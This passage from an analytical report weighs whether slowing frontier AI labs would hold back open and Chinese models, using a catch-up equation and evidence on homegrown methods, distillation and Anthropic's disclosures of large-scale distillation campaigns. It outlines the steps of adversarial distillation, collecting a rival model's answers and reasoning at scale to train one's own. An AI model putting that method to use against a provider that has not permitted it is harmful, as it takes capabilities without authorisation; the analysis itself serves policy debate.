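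Actual growth rates are close enough to make this a serious possibility. In July 2026, scaling01 put OpenAI's trend at 14.3 ECI points a year, Moonshot's at 13.8 and Z.ai's at 16.2. Anthropic's was steeper, at 18 to 25 depending on whether Claude Mythos Preview is included. Moonshot's and OpenAI's trends could have been nearly equal because one company was learning from the other, or because both were spending more on similar methods.

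Equal growth without copying would be an odd coincidence if nothing else connected the companies, but computing power may connect them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds a "constant-ish lag" for open models and offers a weak guess that the capability gap for Chinese models has stayed about the same because the compute gap has. If every developer's effective compute grows tenfold each year and the follower always has a tenth of the leader's, then each year the follower has as much as the leader had the year before. It therefore stays exactly one year behind without copying.

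The real difference in compute is about that large. Epoch AI says Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It also calls its explanation debatable, partly because the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

A change in the leader's speed would provide better evidence, because copying and independence then predict different lags. If the leader speeds up, the backward-looking lag stays the same for the first *L* months in either case. After that, it grows if the follower is independent and stays constant if the follower copies the leader.

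The leaders' pace has had one fairly clear change, when reasoning models arrived in the third quarter of 2024, which scaling01 treats as a break in the trend. In Epoch AI's scores, open models went from 113.1 (Llama 2 70B, July 2023) to 133.1 (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) and then to 151.6 (Kimi K2.6, April 2026). They gained about 14 points a year in both periods, which suggests that open developers were moving at their own pace. However, Llama 2 started about 13 points behind the original GPT-4. With that much to copy, open developers could have advanced quickly even behind a slow leader. The scores fit both explanations, and there is only one such episode to examine.

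### An equation with room for both

The economists Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner. Their first model is the lag rule above, with a lag that gets shorter as adopters become better educated. They were not satisfied with it, because its lag doesn't depend on how much people stand to gain from the techniques they haven't adopted yet.

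In their second model, the technology in use improves in proportion to its distance from the best available. Someone far behind has many proven techniques to adopt, while someone almost level has few. All progress in this model still comes from outside. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) added domestic innovation, so that a country could invent things as well as catch up with the world leader. A simple version for open models is

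d*O*/d*t* = *h* + *k*(*F* − *O*)

The left side is the speed of open progress in points a year. Homegrown progress is *h*, also in points a year, and *k* is the strength of copying. If *k* is 1.25 and the gap is 8 points, copying adds 10 points a year. (Nelson and Phelps used *h* for education, which is a different thing.)

The second term falls to zero when the gap closes, because a follower that has caught up with the leader has nothing left to copy. ByteDance's founder made the same point about distillation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned that without more originality "China will forever be a follower".

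tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities in a similar way. They count domestic compute, talent and data as homegrown. Under US-derived capabilities they list distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers, help from American models and smuggled chips. Chips need different treatment here. A smuggled chip keeps working if Anthropic slows down, so in a calculation about slowing the leaders it belongs in *h*, even though an export ban might remove it.

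The gap stops changing when the follower moves as fast as the leader. If the leader gains *g* points a year, that happens when *g* = *h* + *k* × gap, so

steady gap = (*g* − *h*) / *k*

If the follower copies at all and *h* is below *g*, it ends up growing at exactly the leader's speed, with a constant gap and a constant lag. A constant lag is therefore compatible with the follower making almost any amount of progress of its own.

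The equation can also be used to estimate the size of the ratchet. With *h* = 5 and *k* = 1.25, the gap is the familiar 8 points when the leader gains 15 points a year. If the leader speeds up to 20, then two years later it is 10 points higher than it would have been, the open level is about 6 points higher, and the lead is about 4 points wider. With *h* = 10 and *k* = 0.625, which give the same starting gap, the open level rises by about 4 points and the lead by about 6. If the follower copies nothing, the open level doesn't rise and the lead grows by the full 10 points.

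Restricting access lowers *k* instead. With *g* and *h* unchanged, *k* would have to fall by about 30 percent to lengthen the lag from 6.4 months to the nine that Tom's Hardware reported as a forecast. A cut in rented chips would also lower *h*, so copying might not need to fall as far.

### Three versions of the same slowdown

The following cases are illustrative, and their values of *h* are not estimates. The leader starts at 160 points and the best open model at 152. The leader has been gaining 15 points a year and today slows to 7.5 points a year. Each case uses the value of *k* that produces the 8-point gap before the slowdown. Without a slowdown, the leader would reach 190 in two years and the open model would reach 182.

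| Homegrown progress (*h*) | Strength of copying (*k*) | Follower overtakes | Open level after two years | Change due to the slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points a year | 1.25 | Never | 172.5 | −9.5 |
| 10 points a year | 0.625 | After 1.8 years | 175.6 | −6.4 |
| 15 points a year | 0 | After 1.1 years | 182 | 0 |

With *h* = 5, the follower is still gaining 5 + 1.25 × 8 = 15 points a year when the leader slows down, twice as much as the leader, so the gap begins to close. When the gap is 4 points, the follower gains only 10 points a year. As the gap approaches 2 points, the follower's speed approaches 5 + 1.25 × 2 = 7.5 points a year, the same as the leader's, and the gap stops closing. The leader keeps a small lead, and the free models are much weaker than they would have been without the slowdown.

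With *h* = 10, the follower gains 10 points a year even with nothing left to copy, while the leader gains 7.5, so the gap can't settle at any positive number. The follower takes the lead after 21 months and then moves at its own speed. Yet after two years the open level is still about 6 points lower than if the leader had stayed fast, because the follower lost most of the help it used to get from the leader.

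With *h* = 15, the slowdown doesn't affect the follower, which takes first place after 13 months. ChinaTalk calls this a common intuition about China and argues against it. The leader gives up first place without making the free models any less capable. The best model in the world would still be weaker, at 182 points instead of 190.

In the middle case, slowing down both holds back free models and gives up the lead, although people often argue as if it must do only one. A supporter of racing could correctly point to the 21 months, and a critic to the 6 points. They would still have to decide whether holding back free models is worth losing the lead.

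A leader can safely slow down to *h*, the slowest speed at which it can stay ahead indefinitely. With *h* = 5, a leader moving at 7.5 points a year stays ahead, but one that stopped would lose its lead after ten or eleven months. Whether the "hands over the frontier" reply holds therefore depends on how much the leaders slow down as well as how good the followers are.

The delay may matter more than the difference in points to anyone preparing defences. Open models would have reached 182 after two years. They reach that level about 15 months later with *h* = 5, about eight months later with *h* = 10, and on the same date with *h* = 15.

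It would be hard to tell from the first months of a slowdown which case was true. After six months, the open level would be 158.5 with *h* = 5 and 159.5 with *h* = 15. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159, so a one-point difference would be undetectable. After a year the difference would be about 3 points, which might just be noticeable across several models. The leader would still be ahead after a year in all three cases, though only by half a point with *h* = 15.

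A short pause would use up even fewer of the 8 points. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that a slowdown of about a month would not risk the American lead. The arithmetic supports this for all three values of *h*, since even a complete stop for a month would use up only about 1.25 points.

Existing estimates of how much China copies, such as ChinaTalk's lag of 13 to 14 months without drafting, don't translate directly into *h*. In this equation, a follower that lost all copying would fall further behind every month, rather than settle at a fixed lag, unless its homegrown speed already matched the leader's.

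### Where the equation is too simple

The equation leaves out the time that copying takes. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need a training run of perhaps three months to use it. A slowdown would therefore affect open models later than the worked cases suggest, and the follower with *h* = 10 would take the lead somewhat sooner. Nelson and Phelps suggested combining their two models, so that adoption would depend both on how long a technique has existed and on how profitable it is.

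In the equation, copying also speeds a follower up in proportion to the gap, however wide the gap gets. But a follower that falls too far behind might lack the chips or experienced staff to use what the leader does. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib, 2003) tested a version in which a country with too little human capital can grow more slowly than the leader, and found that it fitted data on countries from 1960 to 1995. If AI works this way, a leader that accelerated enough could leave its weaker followers unable to keep up, which would strengthen the case for racing. However, the strongest follower matters most for free models, and it would be the last to fall that far behind.

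Real progress comes in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 3.4 points more than Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released less than three months earlier. With *h* = 10, a follower that was 3.4 points above the trend at the right moment could take the lead after about nine months instead of 21. The follower might lead only until the old leader's next release, but a government that had agreed to a slowdown on the promise of staying ahead might abandon it before then. A new approach as important as reasoning could move the date of the overtaking much more, in either direction.

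The values of *g* and *h* are also unlikely to stay fixed once AI does much of the research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and expects it to turn increasingly into research speed, because more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. That would let a leader slow down from a stronger position. But followers can also use their own models for research. If those models got some of their ability by copying, then some of what followers copy now will later speed up their own research, and a leader that slowed down afterwards could not reverse that gain.

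Something like this may have happened already, without any automated research. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. This anecdote is weak evidence that some of today's *h* began as a reaction to the leaders. DeepSeek's researchers would presumably not switch to self-driving cars if OpenAI slowed down.

Finally, the equation treats the follower's best model as the best free one, which is true only while followers publish their weights. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba kept its newest top model closed, but Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese company that took the lead might well keep its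 best model closed, as most American leaders do. The equation would then describe that company's private model, and the free models would trail it by a separate lag.

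## Whether followers would reach today's level on their own

If the leaders slowed down, how much that held back open models would depend on *h*, the speed at which followers would advance with nobody ahead of them. No one can observe *h* directly, because followers have always had a leader. The best indirect evidence is what followers have invented themselves and how they have reproduced what leaders did first.

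### Methods that followers invented

China has many capable AI researchers. The Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. That overstates how many work in China, since most of those who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI. Still, the Stanford Review's *We Trained China’s AI Researchers* cites an unnamed researcher at a leading American laboratory, who said that many of the exciting new papers on training models with human feedback came from China.

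The best-known Chinese inventions are two methods that DeepSeek published in 2024, months before OpenAI released o1. One is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs to write a reply. The model compares each new word with all the earlier ones, and to avoid repeating work it caches a set of numbers for every earlier word. With a long document or program, this cache takes up much of a chip's memory and limits how many people the chip can serve. MLA compresses these numbers. Azhar and Petrovic (2026), in *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本*, an account of a visit to 14 Chinese AI companies, report that this shrank the cache by 93 percent. DeepSeek has since shrunk the cache much further. According to insufferable.dev's *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), the cache for a million tokens took up 389 gigabytes in DeepSeek's first model and takes up less than one in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

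The other method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reduces the computing resources that reinforcement learning needs. The usual approach trains a second network, often as large as the model, to estimate how well the model will do on a problem, and then rewards attempts that beat the estimate. GRPO instead has the model try each problem several times and uses the average score as the estimate. If correct attempts score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts are then 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

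Both methods save computing power, which Chinese developers are short of. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) that the shortage led them to look for forms of attention that need less computation, while American laboratories at first just used more chips.

It is often hard to say which country a method comes from. The American researcher Keller Jordan published Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, in 2024. Moonshot then adapted it to very large models, and the American company Thinking Machines Lab used Muon to train its first model, Inkling, in 2026. Moonshot has also developed its own more efficient forms of attention.

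Inkling is the clearest case of an American developer learning from Chinese ones. 字母榜's *沿用DeepSeek架构，美国大模型开始抄中国作业* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines wrote that Inkling's design, which activates only a small part of the network for each token, largely follows DeepSeek-V3. Raschka writes that Inkling's post-training began with synthetic data from open models, including Kimi K2.5. Global Times' *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* cites a Hugging Face report that several of the year's largest American open models build on Chinese models or their outputs.

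But Thinking Machines is not a leader. Its model Inkling scored 29.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while GLM-5.2 scored 40.1 percent. There is much less evidence about the leaders, because they rarely describe their methods. insufferable.dev claims that Western laboratories have copied DeepSeek's cache techniques without acknowledgement, but doesn't show that any particular leader did.

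The claim that OpenAI borrowed a ByteDance idea for GPT-6 Astra is also doubtful. In October 2025 ByteDance published Ouro, a small model that runs its calculations through the same layers several times, and press reports later attributed a similar design to Astra. Raschka treats that attribution as a rumour. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting confused, and such designs have been in the open literature since 2018, according to *What Is a Looped Transformer?*.

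Followers also copy each other. People in the Chinese industry told AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* that many companies wait for DeepSeek's next open model and then improve it, because months of their own experiments can produce worse results than waiting. They said that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 are based on DeepSeek's designs, which the newsletter could not verify. Moonshot and Z.ai have clearly done a lot of their own work too. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion further tokens, and Z.ai built its own software for reinforcement learning. Still, a few companies may produce most of the homegrown progress that the others build on. In that case, *h* could fall sharply if one of those few failed or stopped publishing.

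### What a demonstration is worth

A follower can save a lot of work just by learning that something is possible and roughly how the leader did it. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for making models reason better, and each costs $20 million to test. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that exactly one works and a 50 percent chance that none does.

- On its own, the laboratory will spend $155 million on average and succeed half the time, which is $310 million per success.
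- If a rival shows that one of the ideas works without revealing which, the search costs $110 million on average and always succeeds.
- If the rival also reveals which idea it was, finding out costs nothing and the laboratory pays only the $20 million to make it work.

If the method is worth $150 million to this laboratory, the laboratory will begin the search only once it knows that the search can succeed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several other runners achieved soon after the first.

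When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it gave competitors most of the first kind of information and some of the second. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think before answering, and it published charts showing that scores rose with more of this training and with more thinking time. But it kept the algorithm and the training problems secret, and showed only a few samples of the model's reasoning.

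DeepSeek therefore still had to find a training method before it could release R1 in January 2025. It tried scoring each step of a solution and searching through many partial solutions, but reported that neither worked well. It succeeded with a simpler method, rewarding the model mainly for correct final answers and using GRPO to adjust the weights. OpenAI's o1 gave DeepSeek evidence that reasoning was worth pursuing at scale, but DeepSeek already had GRPO, an important part of the method. It would probably have built a reasoning model eventually without o1, though perhaps not by January 2025.

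Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. For o1, Epoch assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little, so the figure is largely a guess about GPT-4o. Much of the tenfold difference comes from DeepSeek's base model, which took less compute to train and was already out before R1, so the difference does not show that going second saved DeepSeek 90 percent of the work. Neither figure includes failed experiments, where a follower should save the most compute.

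Other laboratories may have been close to building reasoning models when OpenAI announced its own. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, heard that Anthropic had reproduced them about two weeks later. This is hearsay, but if it is true, Anthropic had presumably been working on something similar, and reasoning models would have appeared fairly soon even if OpenAI had never built one.

AlphaFold 2 is a clearer example of how much followers can learn from a demonstration alone. DeepMind showed the system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at a contest in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team produced a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and went directly from related protein sequences to a three-dimensional structure. It didn't know the detailed architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's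 own paper. The team couldn't have distilled DeepMind's model because it had no access to it.

The copy was good but less accurate than the original. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a measure of how closely predicted shapes matched real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent. RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing power to train, by Epoch AI's rough estimates, but Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient overall. The academics also had advantages that followers in language models often lack. They could download thousands of known protein structures for training, and the contest had an exact measure of success. A company that wants to match Anthropic at long programming jobs, for example, first has to build or buy the training tasks.

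### How capabilities spread without copying

Followers can also catch up simply because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a short model. A budget *i* buys a number of calculations that depends on the hardware, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the algorithms then turn those calculations into performance:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

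Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better methods raise *f*ₐ. Together they can cut training costs quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the richest developers also move ahead and usually discover new capabilities first.

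By the figures Abiri cites, matching GPT-3 became about ten times cheaper in two years. Suppose costs always fall at that rate, and some new skill would cost $200 million to train today:

| Training budget | Time until the developer can afford the skill |
| --- | --- |
| $100 million | 7 months |
| $10 million | 31 months |
| $1 million | 55 months |

For each tenfold difference in budget, the developer with less money gets the same skill two years later. When the second developer gets the skill after 31 months, the first can afford ten times the computing power that the skill requires, so it still leads. The skill has spread without distillation or espionage, and the second developer would have got it on the same date even if the first had never trained anything.

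That last point is a problem for the ratchet objection, because this part of the followers' progress would happen whether or not leaders raced. But the simple version of the model assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, no matter who discovers them. If a leader's research produces many of these improvements and others learn about them, slowing that research also slows the fall in costs. Pilz and colleagues note that this sharing has become more uneven. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Leaders' improvements now spread more through leaks, independent rediscovery and researchers who change jobs.

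The table suggests that a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power should be about two years behind. 80,000 Hours gives a lower figure, 13 months. Azhar and Petrovic say China's chips would imply a lag of more than two years, but they put the actual lag at six to eight months. They calculate that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as standard scaling rules predict.

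Azhar and Petrovic attribute this extra capability to efficiency, but their calculation can't show where it comes from. The calculation combines the effects of everything except the amount of compute, including MLA and GRPO as well as distillation, copied techniques and tuning to benchmarks. It would therefore give the same result for a Chinese developer that invented nothing but copied very well.

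These estimates suggest that the best followers, with their own chips and generally available methods, would probably reach today's level one to two years after the leaders did, rather than six to eight months after. The leaders' help would then bring the date forward by between four months and a year and a half. The contribution could be larger, because some of the generally available methods also came from the leaders.

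### Whether ingenuity can make up for a tenfold compute gap

Ho thinks developers with a tenth of the compute probably could not catch up with the frontier by being more inventive or by copying inventions.

Ho expects richer laboratories to keep inventing at least as fast as poorer ones, though he accepts that a shortage of compute can encourage invention. A risky new method that fails wastes less money in a small training run than in a huge one, so poorer laboratories have more reason to try such methods. But researchers need compute to find out whether a method works at scale, and AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, also save proportionally more in bigger training runs. Leading companies pay better too, with early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic about twice those at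 DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Ho's expectation also fits the record so far, since Google and OpenAI developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

Copying inventions also has limits. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if copying were easy. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish. Ho mentions an economic study in which a 10 percent increase in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 percent. He admits that this isn't directly comparable, but doubts that an effect of that size could offset a tenfold disadvantage. He considers distillation the most promising way to catch up, but doubts that it would close the whole gap.

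This is a good argument that followers won't overtake leaders that keep going. It is a weaker argument against the ratchet objection, which doesn't require followers to catch up. Suppose a leader discovers a method that doubles what everyone gets from their chips, and all followers copy it. The compute gap is still tenfold, so the discovery doesn't help anyone overtake the leader. But every follower can now train a better model, so the freely available level rises. The ratchet therefore works even without the methods Ho looks for, which help followers more than leaders.

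### ByteDance's refusal to distil

ByteDance is a partial test of how a Chinese developer fares without distillation, one form of copying. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, ruled out distillation in July 2026 and accepted that the company was falling behind, but the policy began earlier. According to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, which summarises a Chinese report based on anonymous sources, ByteDance told its model team in 2023 to keep text from OpenAI's GPT models out of its training data. It also compared samples of its own models' outputs with GPT's, partly to catch hired annotators who had used GPT to do their work.

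ByteDance's researchers reopened the question of distilling other companies' models at least three times. They did so after DeepSeek released R1, after American laboratories began using Nvidia's Blackwell chips on a large scale, and after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The last time, they proposed distilling only open-weight models, which ByteDance could run on its own servers without breaking into anything or opening fake accounts. Zhang refused that as well. Researchers may still distil ByteDance's own models.

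*字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports a December talk by Zhu Wenjia, a manager of ByteDance's Seed research team. He said that adding trillions of tokens distilled from another company's model improves a model quickly, but the team using the data doesn't know how it was constructed and so doesn't learn to make its own. The team also can't easily tell whether better results come from its own pre-training or from the distilled data. If he is right, distillation raises a follower's level now but makes it slower to learn how to advance on its own.

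Refusing to distill seems to have held ByteDance back. Zhu acknowledged a clear gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees see the refusal as one reason ByteDance's language models trail those of other Chinese laboratories, according to United Daily News' *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」*. Moonshot, a far smaller company, overtook ByteDance with Kimi K3, while ByteDance was reportedly considering $70 billion of capital spending for the year. This suggests that money and talent alone don't determine which company is ahead.

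But ByteDance's own benchmark results put Seed2.0 Pro, which it released in February 2026, close to American models that were two to three months old. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* reproduces the results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Seed2.0 Pro scored 76.5 percent, against 80.0 for GPT-5.2 and 80.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. On the harder SWE-bench Pro it scored 46.9 percent, well below their 55.6 and 55.4 and slightly below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company can evidently get fairly near the frontier without training on its rivals' outputs, at least on tests it has chosen itself.

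It is hard to say how much of ByteDance's position is due to the ban. ByteDance has other income and can afford to offer weaker models for a while, and a company willing to wait might also make other choices that slow it down. It runs Doubao, a very popular chatbot, which must take up many chips that a smaller rival could use for research. It also had strengths elsewhere, particularly in video, and its language models are almost all closed. The ban dates almost from the start of ByteDance's work on large models, so there is no earlier period without it to compare with. Nobody outside the other companies knows exactly how much they distilled.

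ByteDance also gave up only one kind of copying, distillation. Its researchers could still see what o1 could do, read DeepSeek's papers, and hire people from elsewhere. If ByteDance had fallen no further behind than its rivals, that would have shown only that followers can manage without distillation. They might still have needed a leader to show them what to build.

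## How much followers gain by training on leaders' outputs

Several of ByteDance's Chinese rivals appear to have relied heavily on distillation, the method ByteDance gave up. Anthropic says they have collected roughly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models. Outsiders can't measure exactly how much this helped, but most estimates equate the benefit of distillation to having two to four times as much computing power, or to three to six and a half months of progress.

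### From a prompt to a trained model

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described distillation in a 2015 paper (cited in Toner's 2026 testimony to the US Senate). In their method, a weaker model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a stronger one (the teacher) gives to every possible answer. A company that can use a rival's model only as a customer usually sees the model's text but not the probabilities, so it trains on the text. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text, but nearly everyone uses it.

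The process has five steps:

1. The follower collects prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
4. It fine-tunes its own model to predict the remaining answers word by word.
5. It continues with its own reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on further problems.

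CNAS (2026) notes that followers can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. Reasoning is the most valuable output to collect, according to an Anthropic post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A model trained only on the answer to a hard problem learns little about how to solve the next one.

Distillation saves the most work in the last step. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts at each. It will solve only 0.8 percent of the problems even once, so nearly all the computing power is wasted. If imitating a stronger model first raises the success rate to one in four, about 90 percent of the problems will produce a mix of successes and failures, which the model can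 learn from.

Leaders have no better model to imitate, so they must get through the unproductive stage alone. According to the Hindustan Times, American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains on a leader's outputs can skip some of the most expensive part of the leader's work.

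The stronger model can also write training tasks and grade answers to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers sometimes want tens of thousands of new tasks rather than answers.

Distillation is also a common and legitimate technique. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which the model's owner has not permitted. The training works the same way in both.

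### What experiments show about its limits

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI lists the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
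| Qwen 32B (student) | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B (student) | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B (student) | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B (student) | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability. The smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent of its score on AIME, and its GPQA score was not much above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Small models can therefore learn the easier skills, but learning the harder skills requires a student closer to the teacher in size.

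The Hindustan Times cites a study, published in July, of a small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples for the Qwen models, so this is probably the same experiment and not separate evidence. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could see all of its reasoning, so its gains were probably larger than a company distilling Claude could expect.

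Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to convert such results into computing power. He estimated that distilling R1 into Qwen raised its GPQA score as much as several times more pre-training compute would have, and its MATH score as much as a far larger increase would have. Ho distrusts estimates that vary so much between tests, so he also looked at models that do well on many tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with one sixth of the training data. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

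From this he tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities. Distilled models may do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere, and OpenAI's mini models often struggle to recall facts.

A model that only imitates its teacher also has no way to surpass it. A White House memorandum from April 2026 went further and said that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Such exceptions are possible because a follower can learn different skills from different teachers, then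 use its own reinforcement learning to surpass them all in a particular skill. Surpassing the leaders in everything at once this way is much harder.

### What Anthropic says Chinese companies took

Anthropic made two large disclosures, in February and September 2026. The second is part of its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports some of the figures. The claims in both disclosures are the company's own.

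| Disclosure | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of tools |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, programming |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
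| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July | Reasoning |
| September | Z.ai | Over 3.4 million, June and July | Reasoning |

The four September figures add up to about 190 million. The Hindustan Times reports more than 180 million messages from five firms over five months. Anthropic says seven Chinese laboratories ran such campaigns, and Infobae names the other three as Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

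DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is 80 times the total that Anthropic attributed to it in February. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The counts also include requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed to Claude from their own customers. Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those, so not every exchange became training data.

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half of its traffic to it. This detail from February supports the ratchet objection better than any of the totals. If it is accurate, a follower began benefiting from the new model within a day of its release.

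According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and to do research on model design. Any resulting progress would count as derived from a leader, though not through distillation, because Claude was helping Alibaba's researchers rather than supplying answers for a model to imitate.

Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it competes with the accused companies and wants stricter controls on exports to China. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and on 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). In his interview with Froman, McGuire mentioned that the White House has also said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data taken from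 American laboratories. Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence because they could have learned to do this from conversations people posted online.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September claims, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said such accusations by American officials had no basis in fact or law. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies treat a widely accepted technique as theft.

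Large-scale distillation probably took place, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much it contributed. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which calls for sanctions against the companies, says the benefit is difficult to measure from outside.

### Sceptics of distillation

The June 2026 blog post *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. It accepts that data from frontier models is a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but says distillation is "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

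Nathan Lambert takes a middle position, according to Epoch AI. Roughly 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion from Claude. Lambert thinks that much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but he points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings. A follower still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training.

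Some Chinese progress also can't have come from distillation, because a model's answers don't show how its developer built it. For example, DeepSeek would not have learned how to make DeepSeek Sparse Attention by distilling Claude. Chan describes this technique in written testimony to a House committee. It reduces the computation and memory a model needs, and Z.ai has adopted it.

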